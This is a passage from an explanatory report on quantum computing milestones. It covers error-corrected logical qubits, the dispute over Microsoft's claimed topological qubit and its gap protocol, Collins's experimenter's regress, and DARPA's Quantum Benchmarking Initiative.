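Error detection is still a sensible early step. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) places "error-detected computation" between today's noisy circuits and small computations with logical qubits. Detection lets experimenters practise encoding, checking and operating on protected information before they have enough good qubits for full correction. It can also improve results now if the circuits are short enough for a reasonable share of runs to pass the checks.

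Dasu, DeCross and colleagues at Quantinuum (2026) argue in *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* that some post-selection scales. Their example is codes with an even distance, such as 4, which correct most errors and discard only the ambiguous cases. Below the threshold, those cases become exponentially rarer as the distance grows, so the discard rate falls along with the error rate.

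They tested this with four logical qubits on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion machine. Going from distance 2 to distance 4 raised the share of runs that survived each cycle from 94.5 to 97.2 per cent. At those rates, about 6 per cent of runs would survive 100 cycles instead of 0.3 per cent. Logical errors were too rare at either distance to show a difference.

The argument is sound for codes that correct errors, but not for distance-2 codes, where any run with a detected error must be discarded. Present machines are also not ready for long computations. The team's largest error-correcting code held 48 logical qubits, and 62 per cent of runs survived one cycle. At that rate, fewer than one run in 100 would survive ten cycles. A discard rate that keeps falling as the code grows, measured in the same way as Λ, would settle the matter.

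In a test of memory, the 48 logical qubits had an error rate of at most 0.004 per cent per qubit per cycle, compared with 0.011 per cent for unprotected qubits. Dasu and colleagues also entangled 94 logical qubits with a fidelity of about 95 per cent, using a code that detects errors but does not correct them.

### The best results by late 2026

The strongest evidence that errors fall with code size now comes from Helios. In October 2026 Quantinuum used the colour code, a relative of the surface code, and cut the logical error about 12-fold with each step up in size (Ivezic, 2026, *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*). The error per round fell to 0.0005 per cent, which Hughes called a record low (2026, *A new record in quantum error correction*). If the factor of 12 held, five more steps would bring the error below one in 10 billion, whereas Willow would need 22. Ivezic now considers speed the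 main constraint. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* notes that the experiment used 73 qubits and only stored information.

The table sets the main demonstrations against the four milestones. Willow is included because Nature published the result in 2025.

| Demonstration | Logical qubits (physical) | Milestone reached | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Willow | 1 (101) | outlives its best physical qubit; error falls with code size | memory only |
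| Quantinuum, February 2026 | 48 (98) | large count, with less memory error than unprotected qubits | loses 38% of runs per cycle |
| IBM and Chicago, September 2026 | 64 (76) | large count | detects errors only |
| Infleqtion, September 2026 | 30 (80) | count | detects errors only |
| Quantinuum, October 2026 | 1 (73) | error falls with code size | memory only |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase, November 2026 | 12 (97) | none in full, but closest to a long corrected computation | not shown to be fault-tolerant throughout |

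In the last of these, the two companies ran an optimisation algorithm and an algorithm for solving linear equations. The largest run used 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that the parts of the circuit were fault-tolerant, but that the researchers had not shown that the whole computation was.

According to *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026), the first "tiny" computations that were fault-tolerant from beginning to end took place in 2024 and 2025. The fourth milestone therefore depends on running longer computations, and nobody has come near the billions of operations that useful algorithms need. Microsoft and Atom Computing expect to start Magne, a machine with 50 logical qubits made from more than 1,200 atoms, in early 2027.

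### Reporting more than a count

Troyer and colleagues think people use "logical qubit" too loosely, and propose a stricter term, "scalable logical qubit". A machine must correct such a qubit repeatedly during a computation, decode errors in real time, and be able to run any program on it. The qubit's error rate must fall predictably as the error-correcting code grows, and there must be a credible way to build hundreds or thousands more. They want teams to report how many rounds of correction they ran, which operations they demonstrated, how the logical error rate compares with the physical one, and how many logical qubits they had.

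Two of the three work at Microsoft, and Troyer himself had promoted the "well-known 800x improvement" three months before the paper warned that "single headline numbers are rarely meaningful without context". The advice is still good, but one condition may be too strict. It lets the number of physical qubits grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the desired reduction in error. The surface code, which Google used to demonstrate the threshold, needs the square of that logarithm, so the condition would exclude it if read literally.

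Other proposals also combine the number of logical qubits with a measure of how long a computation can run. The Department of Energy blueprint uses the number of logical qubits and of "hard" logical operations (those outside the easily simulated Clifford family) that a machine can perform before errors build up. Hangleiter describes the next generation as 100 logical qubits running up to a million operations. Lall and colleagues call for international agreement on which data and software teams should publish with any benchmark result.

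None of these pairs includes the share of runs a team kept, so each needs that as a third number. Dasu and colleagues already publish this acceptance rate beside their fidelities. Reported the same way, the revised IBM result would be 64 logical qubits, 2,336 two-qubit gates with an effective error of about 0.02 per cent each, and one run in 2,600 kept.

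## Microsoft's topological qubit

Most hardware teams protect a logical qubit by spreading it over many physical ones. Microsoft's own hardware programme aims to build a physical qubit that is already well protected, using states called Majorana zero modes at the ends of thin superconducting wires. The company announced a chip based on this idea in February 2025 and another in June 2026, but many physicists doubt that either contains any Majorana zero modes. No simple measurement can identify them, so Microsoft has relied on a test that its own researchers wrote and whose error rate they estimated on simulated devices.

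### What a Majorana zero mode is

Electrons in a superconductor form pairs. If their number is odd, one is left over, and in an ordinary superconductor holding it requires a minimum energy called the gap. Theorists predict that a wire in a "topological" superconducting phase can hold the extra electron without any added energy. The electron's quantum state then spreads over both ends of the wire, and each half is a Majorana zero mode. *Protocol to identify a topological superconducting phase in a three-terminal device* (Pikulin, van Heck and colleagues, 2021) describes a mode as an equal mixture of an electron and a hole (a missing electron), which makes it electrically neutral.

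The pair of modes stores information in the wire's parity, which is whether it holds an even or odd number of electrons. Both parities have nearly the same energy, and no measurement at one end can tell them apart, so a stray electric field near one end does little harm. QuTech (2026), a Dutch research institute, found that an ordinary charge sensor barely reacted to the parity in its own device. The team instead read the parity by measuring how easily charge could flow into the superconductor.

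Two main sources of error remain. The two modes overlap slightly, so the two parities differ in energy. This difference shrinks roughly as e^(−L/ξ), where L is the wire's length and ξ is the distance over which each mode spreads. An unpaired electron can also enter the wire and flip its parity.

Microsoft's qubit, the tetron, joins two wires in an H shape and so should have four modes. According to Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft's new topological quantum chip*, using it requires two kinds of measurement. A Z measurement reads the parity of one wire, and an X measurement reads the parity of two modes on different wires.

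To make such a wire, Microsoft lays a strip of superconductor over a semiconductor and applies a magnetic field. In the simplest model, the wire becomes topological when

V > √(μ² + Δ²)

where V is the energy the field gives to an electron's spin, μ depends on the electron density, and Δ is the gap without the field. The gap closes when the two sides are equal and reopens beyond that point. Real wires also contain impurities, which can produce ordinary states near zero energy, called Andreev bound states. At the end of a wire, these can look just like Majorana zero modes.

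### The retracted paper

Experimenters first looked for a zero-bias peak, a rise in conductance at the end of a wire when the voltage is near zero. For a Majorana zero mode, theory predicts a peak height of exactly 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. In 2018 a Microsoft-funded team in Delft reported this "quantized" height in Nature.

The team retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour", according to the University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft's quantum computing claims* (2026). Outside physicists who reviewed the work for Delft University of Technology found that the paper left out data that did not fit its claim. They thought the team had been carried away by excitement and had not meant to deceive anyone.

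Andreev bound states can produce even the quantized height, so better data selection would not have been enough. Pikulin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, cited the retraction to illustrate why measurements at the ends of a wire cannot settle the question. They proposed the topological gap protocol, a fixed, automated procedure that gives a yes or no answer.

### The topological gap protocol

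The protocol needs a wire with a metal contact at each end and a grounded superconductor. Experimenters measure how the current at one end responds to a voltage at the same end (the local conductance) and to a voltage at the other end (the non-local conductance). Non-local conductance shows whether electrons can cross the whole wire at a given energy, and therefore how large the gap is.

In stage 1, the experimenters vary the magnetic field and the electron density to find values at which both ends of the wire have zero-bias peaks. They keep only the peaks that survive changes to the junctions between the wire and its contacts. In stage 2, they measure the non-local conductance near those values. The device passes if they find a region where the gap is open, both ends have stable peaks, and the gap closes along at least 60 per cent of the region's boundary.

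A wire can become topological only by crossing a boundary where its gap closes. Pikulin and colleagues observed that this transition has a clearer signature than the topological phase itself. An ordinary wire might have peaks at both ends or a gap that closes and reopens, but it is less likely to have both in the right places.

Microsoft's *InAs-Al Hybrid Devices Passing the Topological Gap Protocol* (2022) reported that four devices passed, with gaps of 20 to 60 millionths of an electronvolt (µeV), and two similar ones failed. It estimated that a region that passes has a less than 8 per cent chance of not being topological. The company had already announced in March 2022 that it could produce the topological phase. Nayak (2022), the head of its quantum hardware work, presented that claim in a talk with the same title as the paper.

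### An error rate from simulated devices

Physicists can calculate whether a simulated wire is topological, which they cannot do for a real one. Microsoft's researchers set the protocol's thresholds using 28 simulated devices and then tested it on 349 more, which had random impurities and covered seven combinations of design and impurity level. Of these, 257 passed, and every passing region was at least partly topological.

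The figure of 8 per cent is therefore not a rate of observed errors. If none of n passing regions is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

When the company repeated the analysis in 2025, the limit was 1.4 per cent for a group with 269 passing regions and 7.9 per cent for a group with 45. The limit depends on how many devices the researchers simulated, so ten times as many error-free passes would have brought it below 1 per cent without adding any information about real wires.

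Microsoft stated that the figure depends on the simulated data being "drawn from the same probability distribution as the data produced by real devices". The researchers checked some of their model's inputs, and the impurity levels they measured fell within the simulated range. But the condition is about the model's outputs, and they wrote that they had not tried to show that simulated conductance plots resembled measured ones.

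A simulation can also omit a mechanism that causes false positives. In 2023 Richard Hess, Henry Legg and two colleagues at the University of Basel described ordinary Andreev states that spread along a wire and mimic a gap closing and reopening. Microsoft's researchers simulated one example, which failed the protocol. In *Reply to Antipov et al., Microsoft Quantum* (2023), Legg, Hess and colleagues showed that the mechanism could pass when combined with ordinary zero-bias peaks.

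It is unclear how common such states are in real wires. Hess, Legg and colleagues (2023) rejected two other physicists' suggestion that the effect needs contrived conditions, and noted that the two had reproduced its main results. If the conditions are rare, Microsoft's estimate may still be roughly right. But if something in the manufacturing process tends to produce them, false passes could be common in the laboratory and almost absent from simulations with random impurities. The National Ignition Facility's designers had a similar problem when their codes left out physics that kept the early targets from igniting.

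The 8 per cent figure also depends on how often the topological phase occurs, because it is a false discovery rate: the share of passes that are wrong, not the share of ordinary wires that pass. Suppose a test passes 60 per cent of topological wires and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If half the wires are topological, about 8 per cent of passes are false. If one in 20 is topological, 61 per cent are false, and if none is, every pass is false. Most of Microsoft's simulated devices had a topological phase, but the protocol was meant to determine whether any real device does.

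Testing real wires that cannot be topological would avoid part of this problem. For example, experimenters could point the magnetic field in a direction where theory rules out the topological phase, then count how many wires still pass. This would estimate the false-positive rate under laboratory conditions, but not how common the topological phase is.

### Majorana 1

On 19 February 2025, Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first quantum processor powered by topological qubits. A paper by the company's researchers, published in Nature the same day, showed much less. The researchers had connected a quantum dot, a tiny pool of electrons, to both ends of one wire to form a loop. An electron can take two routes around the loop, and how the routes interfere depends on the wire's parity and the magnetic field through the loop. The researchers measured how easily charge moved on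 and off the dot, and they interpreted jumps between two values as the parity flipping.

This was a Z measurement, and a qubit also needs an X measurement. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, said Microsoft had built "roughly one half of one qubit" and called the work a significant step.

Even half a topological qubit requires Majorana zero modes, which the paper did not claim to have established. An ordinary state can produce the same jumps if it lies close to zero energy, connects both ends of the wire and is well separated from other states. Legg (2025) pointed out in *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices"* that Microsoft's researchers accepted that a non-topological explanation was possible. According to the blog Live in the Future, Nature's editors wrote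 in the published peer-review file that the results "do not represent evidence" for Majorana zero modes. The announcement and the paper came out on the same day, so Microsoft knew when it chose its wording that the announcement claimed more than the paper did.

### Legg's critique and Microsoft's reply

Legg, by then at the University of St Andrews, argued that measurement choices could determine the protocol's result. At each point in a scan, the protocol defines the gap as the highest voltage at which the non-local conductance stays below 5 per cent of its maximum in the whole scan. A strong signal in one part of the scan can therefore change the result in another. For example, in Microsoft's 2022 paper, a non-topological region that had failed the protocol passed it when the researchers cut off a simulated scan at 2.5 tesla.

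Legg found that the region used for the parity measurement in the Nature paper could come out as gapped or gapless, depending on the range of data. If the wire has no gap, it cannot be topological.

Microsoft answered point by point in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025). It mainly argued that a test can be sensitive to its settings and still rarely be wrong. Changing the range might move the edges of a region or make a good device fail, but would seldom make an ordinary wire pass. In simulations with the top half tesla of the magnetic field removed, more than 80 per cent of passing regions survived, and the highest limit on the error rate rose only to 9 per cent.

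The distinction is sound, but the evidence for it again comes from simulations. It also assumes that experimenters do not choose among ranges after seeing the results. Microsoft replied that the ranges follow from stage 1, with allowances for drift and measuring time, and that it analyses the data after collecting them. Those allowances still leave some room for judgement. Fixing the ranges in advance and publishing every run would have answered the objection better, especially after a retraction over missing data.

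Legg and Microsoft also disagreed about what counted as a correct pass in the simulations. The researchers counted a region as correct if any part of it was topological. Legg complained that this loose definition made more than a third of all simulated conditions topological. Microsoft corrected him, putting the share at about a tenth overall and 37 per cent among conditions that had passed stage 1. But stage 2 covers only the area around those conditions. With over a third of them topological, a passing region could easily include one by luck, so the perfect score is less impressive than it seems.

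Microsoft also conceded two errors, which it considered minor. Its code had used a different setting for simulated data than for real data. With the settings matched, the simulations gave one false pass in more than 700 regions. A bug in the Nature paper's analysis had trimmed the voltage range unevenly. Fixing it changed the gap by less than 5 µeV at more than 96 per cent of points but enlarged the passing region in one device.

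Legg also challenged the researchers' reply to a referee who had asked whether they had looked for parity signals elsewhere. They had replied that theirs was the only passing region "within the explored gate voltage and magnetic field range", but Legg found another in the same device at a higher field. Microsoft said it had meant only the single field strength at which it had measured parity. The researchers may well have meant that, but few readers would take "range" to mean one value.

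### Majorana 2 and the exchange in Nature

In July 2025 Microsoft released more measurements. *Microsoft made a splash with a controversial quantum computer in 2025* reports that Eun-Ah Kim, a physicist at Cornell University, thought they looked more like those of a topological qubit than the earlier ones did. Legg still saw no working topological qubit, or even the basic building blocks of one.

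On 2 June 2026 Microsoft unveiled Majorana 2 and moved its target for a scalable quantum computer from 2033 to 2029, according to PostQuantum (2026). The new devices use lead instead of aluminium. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026), the company's technical paper, reports that the parity of one wire lasted about 20 seconds between flips, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds before. In a test wire that passed the protocol, the gap was about 70 µeV, up from a typical 30 µeV.

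A lifetime more than a thousand times longer is a real improvement, but it is only weak evidence that the wire is topological. The paper treats the rate at which stray electrons enter the wire as separate from the size of the topological gap. Stray electrons have to be rare for the qubit to work, but they could be just as rare in an ordinary superconducting wire.

The company also ran the protocol on a separate test wire, not on the tetron whose parity it measured. It tuned the tetron with a new method, in which a quantum dot at one end changes the wire's parity while another dot measures the effect at the far end. The energy difference between the parities was too small to detect, less than 1 µeV over a range of settings. Theory predicts this for Majorana zero modes, but the model behind the method also allows for an ordinary state near zero energy.

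Legg objected in Scientific American's *Microsoft's new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem* that the data seemed to come from a few instances on a single device, where a random artefact can look like a discovery. Jason Zander, the executive in charge of Microsoft's quantum work, said that Bell Labs did not need to prove that electrons exist before inventing the transistor. That is true, but people could observe a transistor amplifying a signal, and Microsoft has not yet shown a tetron doing a computation.

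Nature published Legg's peer-reviewed critique of the 2025 paper on 24 June 2026, with Microsoft's reply. Legg added that the raw conductance data, which the paper had not presented, showed a highly disordered wire, and that accidental quantum dots could explain the signal. In its 2025 response, Microsoft had argued that strong coupling to the contacts can make a wire look more disordered than it is, and that the parity signal was too large for a wire without a gap. The second argument is a good answer to the charge that the wire had no gap, but it does not show that the gap was topological.

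Neither side has changed its position since. In Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh, another long-standing critic, said the Nature paper probably needed to be retracted. Nayak said that the company stood by its results and that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had moved Microsoft into the final phase of its quantum benchmarking programme. Work on the tetron continues. *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron* (October 2026) concerns the X measurement that the first Nature paper lacked.

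On the published evidence, Microsoft has made cleaner wires and read a long-lived parity in them, but it has not shown that they contain Majorana zero modes. The most direct evidence would come from fusing the modes (combining them) or braiding them (exchanging their positions) and checking that their shared state changes as theory predicts. A simpler test would be to build wires of several lengths and check whether the energy difference between the parities shrinks exponentially with length, much as Google checked that logical errors fell as its code grew. That difference was already too small to measure in the June device, so the test would have to include shorter wires.

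## What the disputes were about, and how they are now judged

Microsoft and its critics accept most of the same measurements but disagree about what they show. Most other disputes over milestones in fusion and quantum computing were similar. ZETA's reported temperature was wrong and the retracted Delft paper left out data, but most published measurements have held up. People argued instead about what a milestone means, which inputs and outputs to count, and which rival to compare a machine with. They also argued about whether a result holds beyond the test conditions, whether a proxy tracks the quantity it stands for, and whether the result matters for the end goal.

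The table lists the main dispute of each kind, with a dash where there was no serious dispute. In quantum computing, the closest equivalent to a system boundary is the choice of which runs to count.

| Case | Definition | System boundary | Baseline | Extrapolation | Proxy | End goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition at NIF | self-heating, or target gain above 1 | laser light, or electricity from the wall | – | codes tested on Nova predicted ignition at NIF | target gain stood in for self-heating | the result helped weapons research more than energy |
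| Magnetic breakeven | Helion called net electricity "not well defined" | ITER's 50 MW left out the site's electricity | – | physicists converted deuterium results to tritium fuel | ZETA's neutrons stood in for a hot plasma | a plant with a gain of 1 would lose power |
| Google, 2019 | whether a job of two and a half days is impractical | – | 10,000 years, or two and a half days | easier circuits gave the score for hard ones | the XEB score stood in for fidelity | the task had no practical use |
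| Later quantum advantage | whether a result needs validation to count | – | new classical methods overtook several claims | an easy circuit set the bound for a hard one | agreement between machines stood in for a known answer | few people need the answers |
| Logical qubits | whether detecting errors is enough | whether discarded runs count | – | Google projected from distance 7 to distance 27 | the number of qubits stood in for computing power | the best results only stored information |
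| Microsoft's qubit | whether half the measurements make a qubit | – | – | simulated wires gave the error rate for real ones | the gap protocol stood in for the topological phase | no tetron has done a computation |

Boundary disputes, which concern what a reported figure includes, are the easiest to settle because both sides accept the same numbers and one of them only has to publish a fuller account. Krivit showed without an experiment that the 50 MW in ITER's public statements left out most of the electricity the site would use, and ITER corrected its website. A team criticized for discarding runs can likewise publish the share it kept.

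Disputes over definitions are harder, partly because people keep changing the definitions after seeing results. Livermore's scientists did so after the August 2021 shot. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved*, a summary of Hangleiter's blog post, says many sceptics did the same after Google's claim, when they began to require that the task be useful, which was never part of Preskill's definition. That criticism is fair to anyone who rejects the later experiments only because they are useless, but it doesn't answer people who doubt that the machines did the task correctly, since that was always part of the claim. The article adds that the milestone was meant to be "undeniable". If so, it has failed in that respect, because fewer than half of the people in Hangleiter's audiences thought anyone had reached it.

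Researchers use the term "quantum advantage" differently, so they can agree on every fact about an experiment and still disagree about whether it showed quantum advantage. Hangleiter applies the term to random circuit sampling, while Lanes and colleagues withhold it from any result that nobody can validate. A third usage appears in *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (Kapit, Love and colleagues, 2025), a report on an American workshop held in May 2024. In a chapter he signed alone, the physicist Peter Love of Tufts University calls a useless demonstration "supremacy" and keeps "advantage" for useful calculations that people would prefer to run on a quantum computer, whether for speed, quality, energy use or some other reason.

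### Fixed and moving thresholds

NIF passed a target gain of 1 by about 50 per cent in December 2022, and the result has stood. Google's margin in 2019 looked far larger, but it lasted two years. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do what Sycamore did in 200 seconds, which would have made Sycamore about 1.6 billion times faster.

The size of a margin matters less than what the result is compared with. Target gain is judged against the laser energy of the same shot, which the team measured and no later discovery can raise. Google compared a measured time with an estimate of how long other people's computers would take. A better algorithm could lower that estimate by any amount, so no margin was certain to be large enough.

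This uncertainty is unlikely to go away. Lanes and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that quantum computers have a substantial advantage over every possible classical method. Even the advantage expected from Shor's factoring algorithm is relative to the best classical algorithms known today. They argue that it is not a failure if a classical method later overtakes a quantum result, because the competition improves both kinds of computing. That is a reasonable view of the science, but it makes quantum advantage an awkward milestone for a funder, who may pay for a result that a classical method overtakes before the next budget.

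Putting a date on the claim partly solves this problem, because "faster than any method known in October 2019" remains true whatever anyone invents later. But a dated claim means little if nobody had yet tried to write a good classical program for the task.

Google tested error-correction codes of different sizes on the same chip, Willow, and the larger codes had lower error rates. Progress in classical computing can't reverse that result, because the test compared the codes with each other and not with a classical computer.

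A fixed threshold is not enough to settle a dispute if people can't measure the quantity. Whether a wire is in the topological phase is a physical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's algorithms, but it is the most bitterly disputed of all the claims because no instrument can measure it directly. JT-60U's equivalent gain is a milder example. The threshold of 1 was fixed, but the fusion power used to work out the gain was calculated rather than measured.

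### How the disputes ended

The December 2022 shot at NIF met both definitions of ignition. The dispute over definitions remains unsettled, but it now affects only the date of the first success. The team failed to reproduce its August 2021 shot, but it has achieved ignition repeatedly since December 2022, which has removed the doubt left by that failure.

Replication also strengthened the case for error correction. Google showed on superconducting circuits that logical errors fall as a code grows, and Quantinuum later showed the same with trapped ions and a different code. An unnoticed fault in Google's chip or analysis could hardly explain both results. The argument over how to count logical qubits continues because it is about the definition of a logical qubit, which a new experiment with more of them does not settle.

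Outsiders ended several disputes over quantum advantage by doing the calculation on a classical computer. It is harder to tell when a claim has survived such attempts, because researchers seldom publish failed simulations. A claim that has withstood many attempts can therefore look the same as one that nobody has tried to simulate. The absence of a classical reply to Google's Quantum Echoes experiment could mean either. The experiment with Qedma is more informative because its team reported which classical methods it tried and where each failed, although the team made those attempts itself.

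Some disputes have faded without being resolved. Nobody refuted JT-60U's equivalent gain of 1.25, but Wurzel and Hsu's chart of scientific gain leaves it out, and a measured breakeven in SPARC would leave it of only historical interest. If Hangleiter is right that many physicists stopped following quantum advantage after the first classical simulation, that simulation still shapes opinion about other experiments.

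None of this has happened with Microsoft's qubit, and the argument continues.

### The experimenter's regress

The British sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of Microsoft's problem in *Changing Order* (1985), which he called the experimenter's regress. Scientists usually judge an instrument by whether it gives the right result. When the right result is in dispute, they need a good instrument to find it, but they can't tell which instruments are good until they know the result.

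Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars in two laboratories had vibrated at the same moments, which he took as a sign of passing waves. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. Either their bars were not good enough to detect real waves, or there were no such waves and something was wrong with Weber's bars. By the mid-1970s almost everyone had rejected his claim. Collins argued that the experiments alone could not have forced this conclusion, and that physicists also relied on their opinions of one another's competence and on other social judgments.

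Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists had good evidence about the instruments that did not depend on whether the waves existed. Weber's critics had calibrated their bars with small electrical pulses of known energy, and their method of analysis detected these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber had also made mistakes that anyone could check. He reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's, but because of a time zone mix-up, the recordings he compared were about four hours apart.

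Collins answered that calibration assumes the test pulse resembles the unknown signal. Weber had similarly argued that his method was better suited to real waves than to artificial pulses. Franklin pointed out that some critics had also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing.

Franklin has the better account of how this dispute ended, since the evidence against Weber came from several directions. But Collins identified the weak point of any calibration, which is only as good as the resemblance between the test case and the real one. The milestone disputes differ a great deal in this respect:

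- For target gain the regress hardly arises. Physicists can check neutron detectors and laser energy meters on sources that have nothing to do with ignition.
- The Chicago team calibrated its machine on circuits that differed from the hard ones only in lacking T gates. Later classical simulations of two of the hard circuits agreed with the fidelity it had certified.
- Google's simplified circuits left out some of the gates, so the resemblance was weaker. It was still close enough, as the direct calculation of 2024 showed.
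- Microsoft tested its protocol on simulated wires. Nobody has an independent way of knowing whether a real wire is topological, so nobody can check the resemblance where it matters.

Microsoft is therefore close to the circular problem Collins described. If a wire passes the protocol, a critic who believes the wires are ordinary will conclude that the protocol is faulty, while a supporter will conclude that the wire is topological. Braiding or fusing the modes would offer a way to resolve the disagreement, because theory predicts results that should be much harder to reproduce with ordinary states.

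### Separate teams for the claim and the challenge

Love thinks that physicists should treat claims of quantum advantage as seriously as claims about gravitational waves or dark matter. In his chapter of the workshop report by Kapit and colleagues, he argues that establishing an advantage is "inherently adversarial". A fair comparison needs the best possible quantum and classical calculations. Few groups have the skill to do both, and a group that builds quantum computers has little reason to work hard on a classical program that would make its machine look unnecessary. He concludes that different groups should do the quantum and classical calculations.

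Google, BlueQubit and IBM's experimenters all published estimates of how long classical computers would take to do the same task, and these later proved far too long. Each error favoured the team that made it. The estimates may still have been honest, because an estimate based on known methods can't account for faster ones found later.

The Chicago experiment also shows why the groups should stay separate. The challengers who became co-authors assessed the second circuit only against their own exact method. Qiu and colleagues, who had not joined, found another method that worked. Bringing critics into a project improves its design, but the project then needs new ones who are independent of it.

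Love suggests making the contest more formal. In a registered report, a team would publish its target calculation and quantum method before running the experiment. Programmers could then try the calculation on classical computers, and the team could revise the target if it proved easy. This would mainly help avoid premature announcements. It would save little quantum computing time, since the quantum part of the Chicago experiment took only about 15 minutes. The Quantum Advantage Tracker now hosts a similar contest, though mostly for results that teams have already obtained.

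His proposals also include public competitions in which every entrant works on the same problems, like those for programs that solve logic puzzles, and a market in which researchers trade tokens. In an existing proposal for such a market, a security pays one dollar if someone solves a given problem by a given date. A low price means traders expect the problem to be hard, and anyone who can solve it profits by buying the security first. The market would need a trusted source of problems, because someone can build a hard-looking problem around an answer they already know, as with BlueQubit's peaked circuits.

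According to Love, quantum advantage will arrive when the machines are large enough and "classical ingenuity has been exhausted". Nobody can observe the second condition, so in practice a community has to decide how much failed effort is enough. This is easier with a record of who tried and for how long.

An adversarial contest also needs critics with the means to challenge a claim. Anyone with enough computing power can try to simulate a published circuit, but Legg can't build Microsoft's devices and had to work from the data and code the company released. Where the critical evidence is inside a company, the alternative is to give a trusted outsider access to it.

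### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA has taken this approach since mid-2024. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative aims to find out whether any design can become a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines this as a computer whose computational value exceeds its cost. The initiative can approve every company or none. The table shows the stages and the companies with active contracts on 8 October 2026.

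| Stage | What the evaluators examine | Length | Largest award | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the concept for a complete machine | 6 months | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B | the research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed | about 12 months | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | whether the machine can be built as designed and works as intended | about 36 months | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

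Under its solicitation, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), DARPA pays for Stage A in instalments that depend on reports. In Stage C, its payments in any year cannot exceed half of what a company spends on developing its machine, so each company must get at least as much money from other sources.

The judges come mainly from government laboratories and government-funded research centres, such as Los Alamos and Johns Hopkins. Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans ‘major expansion’ of quantum computing push next month* (2025) reports that DARPA wanted experts with no financial stake in the outcome. *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025) reports that by July 2025 there were 293 judges from 11 organisations, equivalent to about 138 full-time staff. Engineers grade each Stage A concept on 50 items, from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Physicists examine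 the riskiest parts in depth, and a third group estimates what the machine would be worth. In Stage C, the judges can also work in a company's laboratories and test its components in their own laboratories.

The programme deliberately ignores incremental records. Joe Altepeter, who managed it in 2025, told Breaking Defense that using the wrong measure of progress could be like judging a space programme by the greatest height anyone had reached. By that measure, someone on a ladder would beat engineers testing a rocket motor on the ground. This is a good objection to counting qubits. But the programme's evaluators have to judge whether a plan will work, and that judgement is less certain than a measured result and harder for outsiders to check.

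Altepeter had expected nobody to reach the final stage and said that "we're definitely trying to eliminate companies". Of the four companies in the pilot programme that preceded the initiative, Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage in February 2025, while Atom Computing and QC82 dropped out. By April 2025, 18 companies had entered the initiative's first stage, and 11 of them moved to Stage B that November. In October 2026 DARPA promoted four of those 11, including Atom Computing, to Stage C (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). DARPA now considers it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

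Microsoft's Chetan Nayak cited the company's place in Stage C, the final stage of DARPA's evaluation, in answer to Legg's critique. PostQuantum's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* calls it a category error to treat admission to that stage as a verdict, because the stage exists to test the companies' claims. Micah Stoutimore, who now runs the DARPA programme, described it similarly, telling Stanciuc that Stage C is where "we begin moving from plans to proof".

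The stages also do not rank the companies' hardware. Quantinuum, which has some of the best published results on logical qubits, is in Stage B. PsiQuantum had not publicly demonstrated a logical qubit by August 2026, according to PostQuantum, and neither had Microsoft on its own hardware. Both had started earlier, in a pilot for "underexplored" designs, which favoured companies that had demonstrated less.

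Secrecy is a more serious weakness. Evaluators sign agreements to protect the companies' data, and DARPA promises to share its findings with other parts of the US government, not with the public. The companies can choose which of their own results to publish. Outsiders therefore see which companies advance but seldom learn why. Even a company's absence from DARPA's list is ambiguous, because the agency removes companies that have finished one stage and are waiting for their next contract. DARPA probably needs confidentiality to get access, since few companies would show their unpublished failures to a panel that might reveal them. But because of that confidentiality, the evaluation can't settle a scientific dispute, though it can guide government spending.

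The criterion is better than most of the milestones it replaces. A computer worth more than it costs is useful by definition, and it would fail the test if a laptop could do the same job for less. But calculating that value can reopen the old disputes. DARPA told applicants that it will generally measure value in dollars and that it expects them to describe their own method. One company might count only the cost of running its machine, while another might include the years of development. The result also depends on the classical baseline, and DARPA acknowledges in its solicitation that for most proposed uses nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best classical alternatives. DARPA's own applications experts can correct an applicant's optimism, but they are also estimating the value of a machine that does not exist.

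Money may also affect the outcome. Six awards of $300 million would total $1.8 billion. Altepeter described a programme of more than $1 billion and worried that he might not be able to fund every company that qualified.

### The Energy Department's fusion milestones

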